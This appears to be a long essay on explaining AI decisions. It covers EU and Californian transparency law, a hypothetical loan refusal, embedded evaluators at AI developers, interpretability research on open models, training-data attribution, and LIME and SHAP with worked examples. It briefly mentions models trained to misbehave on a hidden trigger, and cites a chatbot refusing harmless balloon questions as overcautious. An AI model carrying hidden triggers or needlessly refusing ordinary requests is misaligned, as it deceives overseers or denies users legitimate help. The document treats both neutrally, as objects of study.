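Some companies fit the description of the public's agents better than others. Banks must follow laws meant to protect credit applicants, so the public has a clear interest in how a bank decides who gets credit. A company that sells a general chatbot has customers, and it is less obviously acting on the public's behalf when the chatbot refuses to discuss a topic such as balloons.

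Cofone and Strandburg also say that people exaggerate technical opacity as a barrier to useful disclosure. They argue that the decision-maker chose how complex a model to use, that simpler models often perform nearly as well, and that even an inscrutable model has objectives and training data that its developer can describe. The first two arguments are persuasive for the bank, which could have used a simple scorecard, but not for the developer of a large language model, because no readable system has comparable abilities. The third holds for both, but describing objectives and data helps only with the policy question and part of the origin question. Cofone and Strandburg are therefore right that complexity is a bad excuse for withholding documents, but those documents would not explain the internal steps behind a model's answer.

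### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. This documentation covers the model's architecture and size, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and where the training data came from. Developers must also give companies that build products on the model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do, and must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

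The public gets less information, in the form of a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content that developers must publish using the AI Office's template. They must list the main datasets and, for text taken from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected. They don't have to list individual works. These duties began in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, demand access to source code to do so, and fine developers that don't comply.

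Article 86 of the same Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

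A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems on that list from August 2026 to December 2027. Its effect on Article 86 is less clear. That article is in a different chapter from those duties, so it seems to have taken effect in August 2026 as planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them was also postponed. On a strict reading, the right applies to no systems until December 2027, and a person who relied on it before then might have to persuade a court to read the Act differently.

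The EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. Scholars long disputed whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that it meant an explanation of the individual decision, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her creditworthiness was too low according to an automated assessment.

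The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither would be intelligible to her. The court also ruled that a company can't refuse simply by invoking trade secrets, but must show the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at risk, and the court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

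California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing these risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses, summarises their assessment of the risks and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A separate Californian law requires a general summary of training data.

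### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in Vienna builds a lending system on a closed language model. The model scores each application, and the bank's software rejects every applicant who scores below 60. An applicant who scored 54 asks why. The table shows what each law offers her, with two American laws for comparison.

| Law | What an applicant can obtain | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The developer's public summary of training content | Origin, in outline only |
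| GDPR, Article 15 | How the bank used her data to reach the result | Input, and policy as far as the bank's own rules go |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, perhaps only from December 2027 | Input, and the bank's policy |
| California's frontier law | The developer's public framework for catastrophic risks | Policy, but nothing relevant to the loan |
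| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific main reasons for the refusal | Input |

The bank can answer the input question without knowing the model's internal steps. It can change one fact in the application, run the system again and compare the scores. If raising her monthly income from €2,400 to €2,900 moves the score from 54 to 63, the bank can tell her that income made the difference. It has to use the same version of the model that scored her, and it should repeat the test, because a language model may give different scores to the same application. The method needs only text output, so the developer's secrecy does not excuse the bank from giving this kind of explanation.

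American lenders have a similar duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They have to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, usually no more than four, such as credit card balances too high for her limits. They can't tell her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

The bank and the developer each hold part of the policy answer. The bank chose the cut-off of 60 and wrote the instructions telling the model what to look for, and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling seems to cover both as part of the procedure the bank actually applied. The developer chose what to reward during training, which may have led the model to count irregular income against applicants. The documentation describing that choice goes to regulators and, in a reduced form, to the bank, but Article 53 gives the applicant no right to it. A court would also have difficulty examining the developer's trade secrets,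 because the bank can submit only what it has, which does not include the weights.

A loan officer's involvement complicates the applicant's rights under the GDPR, because Article 15's guarantee covers only fully automated decisions. In 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it may be the more useful right for applicants whose cases a person truly reviews, once it clearly applies.

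None of these laws gives her an answer to the mechanism question, and she probably doesn't need one. She would understand a trace of the model's calculations no better than the formula the court considered inadequate. She needs to know whether the bank got her income wrong, whether a different figure would have changed the result and whether the grounds were lawful. Training data could matter if she suspects that the model learned to penalise her neighbourhood or nationality. Tests on many similar applicants would probably show whether it did, which a list of web domains would not.

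### Evaluators inside the company

If it is easier to justify keeping secrets from the public than from an auditor, confidential access is an obvious compromise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

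According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with this access can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions that shape them and talk to staff. They could therefore investigate questions that outsiders can't, including those about origin and policy, for which public evidence is especially thin. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. But Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

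The most detailed public result so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its work at Anthropic began in August, a month before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices by October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though with high uncertainty.

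METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Despite its concerns about competition, Anthropic gave METR access that helped a few evaluators understand its models better, but the public received their conclusions without much of the supporting evidence.

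In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private report could hardly have made that case with confidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, and it took no payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny. Accenture's position is more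 awkward because Anthropic is paying it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic itself prefers pooled or government funding.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it, whereas a bank can't turn its supervisor away. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same month Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained in a letter to Amodei that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested after several cybersecurity incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little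 if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

Anthropic now favours making such access compulsory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in November. The Decoder reported that the company's proposed rules would require developers of the most capable models to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from picking the most lenient one. This would meet much of Gyges's objection, since a developer could no longer refuse evaluators altogether. But the public would still see only what the developer let evaluators publish, unless the law also gave someone else the final say over redactions, as the Court of Justice did for trade secrets in credit scoring.

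Even well-protected evaluators could answer only some questions about a model. METR aimed to measure how fast Anthropic's research was moving and how dangerous the results might be, not to find out why Claude gives particular answers. An evaluator with full access could trace a refusal to a filter rule or a training target and confirm that the company had described it honestly. To explain the model's internal steps, the evaluator would have the same weights and the same incomplete methods for reading them as Anthropic's own researchers.

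## Why open models remain hard to explain

Researchers have not yet explained even the models that anyone can download, so secrecy is not the main obstacle. They can explain more about those models than about ChatGPT or Claude, but how much more depends on the question and on what the developer released.

Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are open-weight models, but their developers have kept the training data private. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI makes its OLMo models fully open by publishing the training data, the code and versions saved during training along with the weights. *Dolma* (2024) describes the open corpus of three trillion tokens that the institute assembled.

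| Question | Qwen3 or Kimi K3 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anyone can test it, with exact probabilities | The same |
| Mechanism | Anyone can trace and alter internal steps, as far as current methods allow | The same, and at many points during training |
| Origin | Outsiders can guess, or train the model further and watch what changes | Anyone can search the data; retraining is possible but expensive |
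| Policy | Outsiders know what the developer chose to publish | Anyone can read the data filters and training targets, though not always the reasons for them |

Open weights remove most of the obstacles to answering input questions. A person who runs Qwen3 on their own computer knows that no hidden filter or second model wrote the reply. They can also read exact token probabilities, so they can detect small effects without collecting thousands of replies.

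Some open models are released with their training data and others without it, which affects whether outsiders can trace where a behavior came from. For example, Qwen2.5-32B's predecessor tends to refuse some requests that mention an identity, but Qwen2.5-32B does not. Both models are free to download, but Alibaba hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't find out which change stopped the refusals. If two versions of OLMo differed in this way, anyone could compare their training data, which is public.

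Independent researchers have used their access to open models to build interpretability tools. Neuronpedia, a public site for such tools, lists sparse autoencoders they built for Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the 7-billion- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. This work has not produced a full account of how any of these models reaches its answers. The Olmo models are also far smaller than Kimi K3, so even a complete explanation of one might not apply to the largest models.

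### What training leaves unspecified

Open models are hard to explain partly because the training error depends only on the probability that the model gives to the next token. Two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities therefore have the same error. They may differ trivially, for example in the order of the neurons within a layer, or they may compute the probabilities by different methods.

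*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that learned to add on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier researchers had found networks that treat each number as an angle and add the angles. For 8 + 6, this means adding 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

Networks with a similar design often learned another method. They find the point halfway between the two numbers and use the line that runs through it and the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, as does the midpoint of 5 and 9, which also add up to 2. For 1 + 1, the point is at 30°, on the other end of the same line. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 falls on this line. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. That may be why trained networks often run several imperfect copies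 of the method in parallel.

Changing the width of a network that adds numbers, or the strength of its attention, could switch it abruptly between two methods of addition. Nobody chose either method, and a person who saw only correct sums couldn't tell which one the network used.

How much the methods differ depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined networks of both types and found that, at a more abstract level, they carry out the same procedure, a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that one network may contain several mechanisms for a job that an engineer would handle with a single piece of code, and that these may interfere with unrelated behaviour. If that is common in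 language models, an explanation that is correct for one prompt could be wrong for a similar one.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the initial training on text, specifies even less about how the model should reach its answers. The model writes several replies, a grader scores each one, and training makes the better replies more probable. In its simplest form the update is w ← w + η R ∂log p/∂w, where w is a weight in the model, η is the step size, p is the probability of the whole reply and R is the amount by which its score beats the average. A correct final answer gets the same score whether the model derived it, remembered it or guessed.

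These later rounds of training start from a network that already has working parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. An explanation of the original model may therefore stay partly valid. But they studied experimental models that had been deliberately trained to show particular behaviours, such as bad behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, and long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks may change a model more.

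### Several accounts of one network

Even when researchers have the finished network, they may find that several incompatible explanations fit it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and accept either.

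The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit, meaning every set of connected parts that might compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 that did so perfectly. Each allowed an average of about 536 ways to assign logical operations to its neurons, giving about 45,500 candidate explanations. The researchers also started from two chosen algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

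Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four operations.

A language model can also contain different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, using the standard test of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a small set of connections that could pick the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Each search found a circuit that used about 4% of the model's connections and got every example right. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined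 total.

When Chen and colleagues deleted only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Yet 93% of the second circuit remained, and the complete second circuit scored 100% on its own. Either the 96 shared connections are very important or the surrounding connections interfere. In both cases, a circuit's performance on its own doesn't reliably show what it does inside the full model.

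Two circuits that look different may also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the text, and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked on the other's inputs, and the researchers could swap internal activations between the two cases. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Much of the apparent disagreement came from incidental connections that the search had kept.

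Explanations also depend on which units of a network researchers study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from large components were consistent across examples of a task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), CarolusRenniusVitellius argues that the field still needs a clearer idea of what a network's units of computation are.

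These problems affect how far people should trust a demonstration. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When they removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets. Yavuz replaced each subset's activations with those from an easier question whose answer is Simba. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the answer. On similar riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for that model and in 7 of 8 for Google's Gemma-3-1B.

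Yavuz also found 12 neurons that passed the usual checks on questions about capital cities but seemed to carry no information about any city. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from a question about a different capital made almost no difference, because the values hardly varied between questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes an even clearer failure, in which several popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

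Having several explanations is not always a problem. An engineer who wants to stop a model from refusing questions about balloons can use any explanation that leads to a working repair. It becomes a problem when two explanations agree on every prompt tested so far but predict different answers to a new one. Trying the new prompt can often settle the disagreement. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers soon run out of tests, while a language model accepts an unlimited number of prompts. The toy XOR results therefore probably overstate how many explanations of a language model would survive thorough testing, though they do show that one good fit isn't enough to establish an explanation.

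### Three features in two neurons

For years, the superposition hypothesis also gave researchers a reason to expect single neurons to be uninterpretable. It holds that a network has patterns of activations, called features, that each correspond to some property of the input, and that it represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to record whether a text is in French, whether it is about tennis and whether it is about tax. It can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, with 120° between them:

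- French: (1, 0)
- Tennis: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network records a text by adding the directions of the features present in it. A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying the two stored numbers by the two numbers for that feature and adding the results. A French text about neither tennis nor tax is stored as (1, 0). The reading for French is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The readings for tennis and tax should be 0 but are both −0.5, a false signal called interference. If the later layer replaces negative readings with zero, as many networks do, the interference disappears.

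The scheme works less well when features occur together. A French text about tennis is stored as (0.5, 0.87), which gives readings of 0.5 for French, 0.5 for tennis and −1 for tax. The layer finds the right two features, but at half strength. A French text about both tennis and tax is stored as (0, 0), so the network loses all three features.

Packing features together is therefore worthwhile only if they rarely appear in the same text. If each of three features appears independently in 1% of texts, about 3% of texts contain at least one, and only about 1% of those contain more than one.

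Someone studying only the first neuron would see it respond to French with 1 and to both tennis and tax with −0.5, with no apparent reason for treating tennis and tax alike. Researchers call a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things polysemantic. If a model packed thousands of features this way, most of its neurons would look like random mixtures. That expectation led many researchers to give up on interpreting individual neurons and train sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

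But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the same two neurons store only French, as (0.71, 0.71), and tennis, as (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition.

### The case for readable neurons

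In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 article that introduced much of that evidence, so the essay was partly a retraction.

The evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of Cammarata's essay, reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of flame. He thinks the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera.

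Cammarata's alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary.

Two experiments on image networks support this view. In one, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern changes to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. In the other experiment, which 高 describes, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were readable and had broader roles, with one covering curves and rings that ten separate neurons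 had handled before. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict unrelated features packed together. But this layer may be an easy case, because curves appear in most images and the hypothesis predicts packing mainly for features that rarely occur together.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with small offshoots. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, by its most generous measure.

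Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score. The percentages depend on what the auditor counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The comparison with 2023 is also loose, since the models, tools and standard of success all changed.

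Other researchers have found support for parts of the argument. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and promotes the word "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

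In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a second model short written descriptions of neurons and asked it to predict when they would activate. The second model was right 95% of the time, but it had to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text, which is easier than distinguishing it from near misses. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

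Superposition might still exist elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Cammarata could then be right about neurons without the superposition hypothesis being wrong in general.

### Whether readable neurons explain a model

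If Cammarata's figures are correct, researchers will have something like a labelled list of parts. To explain a model's answer, they also have to show which parts mattered and how those parts worked together.

Open models are hard to explain partly because they have so many parts. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At the largest model's rate, a 250-token reply involves some 70 million neuron activations. Many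 of them may be irrelevant to a given question, but finding the relevant ones is most of the work of explanation.

Labels for individual neurons also explain little about how neurons work together. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Neurons are only part of the model, and attention determines which earlier words can affect each step.

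*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and should do so on unfamiliar material, such as nonsense text, attempts to get round safety rules, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. When a model refuses the question "How do I blow up a balloon?", knowing that a neuron for explosions was active adds little to noticing the words "blow up". A useful explanation would predict which harmless uses of "blow up" the model refuses and which it answers. Readable neurons would make such an explanation easier to write and test, but so far they are mainly evidence that the work is possible.

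### Tracing behaviour to training data

Understanding every neuron in a model would still not explain where a habit came from. The most reliable way to find out is to remove some training examples, retrain the model and see what changes. Kim and Kim did this with 1,280 examples. Nobody can repeat training on trillions of tokens for every passage that might be responsible, so researchers use training-data attribution, a group of methods that need less computation to link an output to the data behind it.

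Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting a training example without retraining. For a training example z and an output q, the estimated change in the model's error on q is

Δ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L lists the slope of the error for each weight. H describes how those slopes change as the weights change. A positive result means deleting z would make q less likely, so z probably helped to produce q.

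For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each. The average is 10 and one of the numbers is 60. The slope for that number is 10 − 60 = −50, and H is 1, so the method predicts that deleting it would move the weight by −50/100, from 10 to 9.5. The true average of the remaining 99 numbers is 9.49.

For a model with eight billion weights, H would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which it generally hasn't for large models. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output and not just its wording, and a search for matching text would miss that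 connection. But influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases, so the method may have missed relevant passages that were worded differently.

Influence functions also have trouble with repetition. If a model learns the same habit from a thousand pages, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page may get a score near zero even though together they account for the habit.

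Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, searched the training data directly for the model's own words. The tool uses a sorted index to find the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the data, then ranks the documents that contain them. It is fast enough to search trillions of tokens, and it can show that a model is repeating a sentence, a joke or a mistake from a particular source.

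OLMoTrace does badly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. Each new name breaks up a match, so "total = price * tax" and "sum = cost * tax" have little text in common even though they do the same calculation. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on seven-token snippets, which seldom contained a renamed variable, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower.

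Finding a training document that matches a model's output doesn't prove that the document caused it. A search for "Sorry, but I can't help" would find many documents, and removing most of them might not change the output. The sensible test is to pick likely examples with a search or an influence score, then retrain a small model without them. Anyone who can pay for the computing can do this with OLMo. With Qwen3, outsiders can only test data they supply themselves, so they can learn what could have produced a habit but not what actually produced it.

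A model trained by reinforcement learning is shaped partly by its own replies during training and the scores they received. Even a complete archive of training documents leaves these out, so a developer has to save and release them too before anyone can search them.

### Whether the barriers are intrinsic

Some people conclude from all this that large models are unexplainable by nature. The evidence from open models is too mixed to support that.

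Even a network of six neurons can have several explanations that fit. In toy networks, the problem gets worse as the network grows but eases when it must perform more tasks, and nobody has shown which effect dominates in a language model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues also point to proofs that some of the searches interpretability requires are computationally intractable. Such proofs usually concern exact answers in the hardest cases, so a method that often finds a good explanation may still be possible even if none can always find a perfect one.

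Some of the difficulty comes from design choices that developers could change. InceptionV1 became much more readable when Cammarata changed its architecture but kept its size and data the same. If the same is true of language models, their developers could make readability a design goal.

The optimistic view is also unproven. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that they think must be true for the field to succeed. Better results on individual neurons make success more plausible but can't prove it, because a model made of readable parts might still combine them in ways too complicated for a person to follow.

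One limit is probably intrinsic. A model that has learned millions of unrelated facts and habits can't be described both briefly and completely, any more than an encyclopaedia can. The origins of some habits may also be impossible to explain briefly, because thousands of training passages each contributed a little. No one could therefore read and hold in mind a full account of a large model, but a full account isn't needed to explain a single behaviour, such as why the model refused a question about balloons.

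## Explanations drawn from inputs and outputs

Without looking inside the model, researchers can often find out which words in a prompt led to a refusal. They do this by applying one of several standard procedures to a finished model that was not designed to be readable, and they call the results post-hoc explanations.

Most of these procedures are feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Here, a feature is a word, a pixel or an entry on a form, not a pattern in a model's activations. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have altered the output.

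| Method | What it reports | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A simple formula that imitates the model near one input | Outputs |
| SHAP | The average effect of adding each part of the input | Outputs |
| Gradients and integrated gradients | How steeply the output changes with each part of the input | Weights |
| Counterfactuals | A small change that would alter the result | Outputs, though having the weights speeds up the search |

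Outsiders can use three of these methods on a closed model, so secrecy prevents relatively few explanations of this kind. Knowing what the scores mean is a harder problem than secrecy.

### Imitating a model near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain one output, LIME makes many copies of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy and records the scores. It then looks for a weighted sum of the parts that matches those scores, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, it chooses the formula g that minimises

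Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's score for the copy z, and Ω(g) penalises formulas with too many terms. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, at a rate set by the user's choice of σ.

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of film reviews, and a researcher gives it every possible selection of words from "not very good":

| Words kept | Score |
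|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| good | 0.6 |
| not | −0.1 |
| very | 0 |
| not good | −0.5 |
| very good | 0.8 |
| not very | −0.1 |
| not very good | −0.6 |

If σ is so large that all eight versions count equally, and the formula may use all three words, LIME gives "not" −0.68, "good" +0.13 and "very" +0.03. If σ is tiny, only the full phrase and the three versions missing one word matter, and the values become −1.4, −0.5 and −0.1. So "good" counts as praise when σ is large and as criticism when it is tiny. Neither answer is a mistake, because adding "good" raises the score on average across all the versions but lowers it from −0.1 to −0.6 when the other words are "not very".

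The formula may also imitate the model poorly. At the wide setting, it predicts −0.25 for the full phrase, which the model scored at −0.6. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested telling users how well the formula fits, which would help here. Longer inputs have too many possible versions to try them all, so LIME samples them at random, and two runs can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results.

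### Sharing the credit among words

Lundberg and Lee proposed a more principled way to choose the scores in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their method, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with an empty input, adds the words one at a time and credits each word with the change it makes. Because the change depends on which words are already there, SHAP averages over every possible order:

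φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. The number of words is n, and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Three words have six orders. The words always keep their usual places in the phrase, so only the order of adding them varies:

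| Order of adding | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| not, good, very | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| very, not, good | −0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| very, good, not | −1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| good, not, very | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| good, very, not | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **−0.7** | **0** | **0.1** |

The averages add up to −0.6, the score of the full phrase. "Not" accounts for most of the negative score, which seems right. "Very" gets zero even though it changes the result, so a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the word. Adding "very" raises "good" from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers "not good" from −0.5 to −0.6. The increase of 0.2 occurs in one order and the decrease of 0.1 in two, so they cancel.

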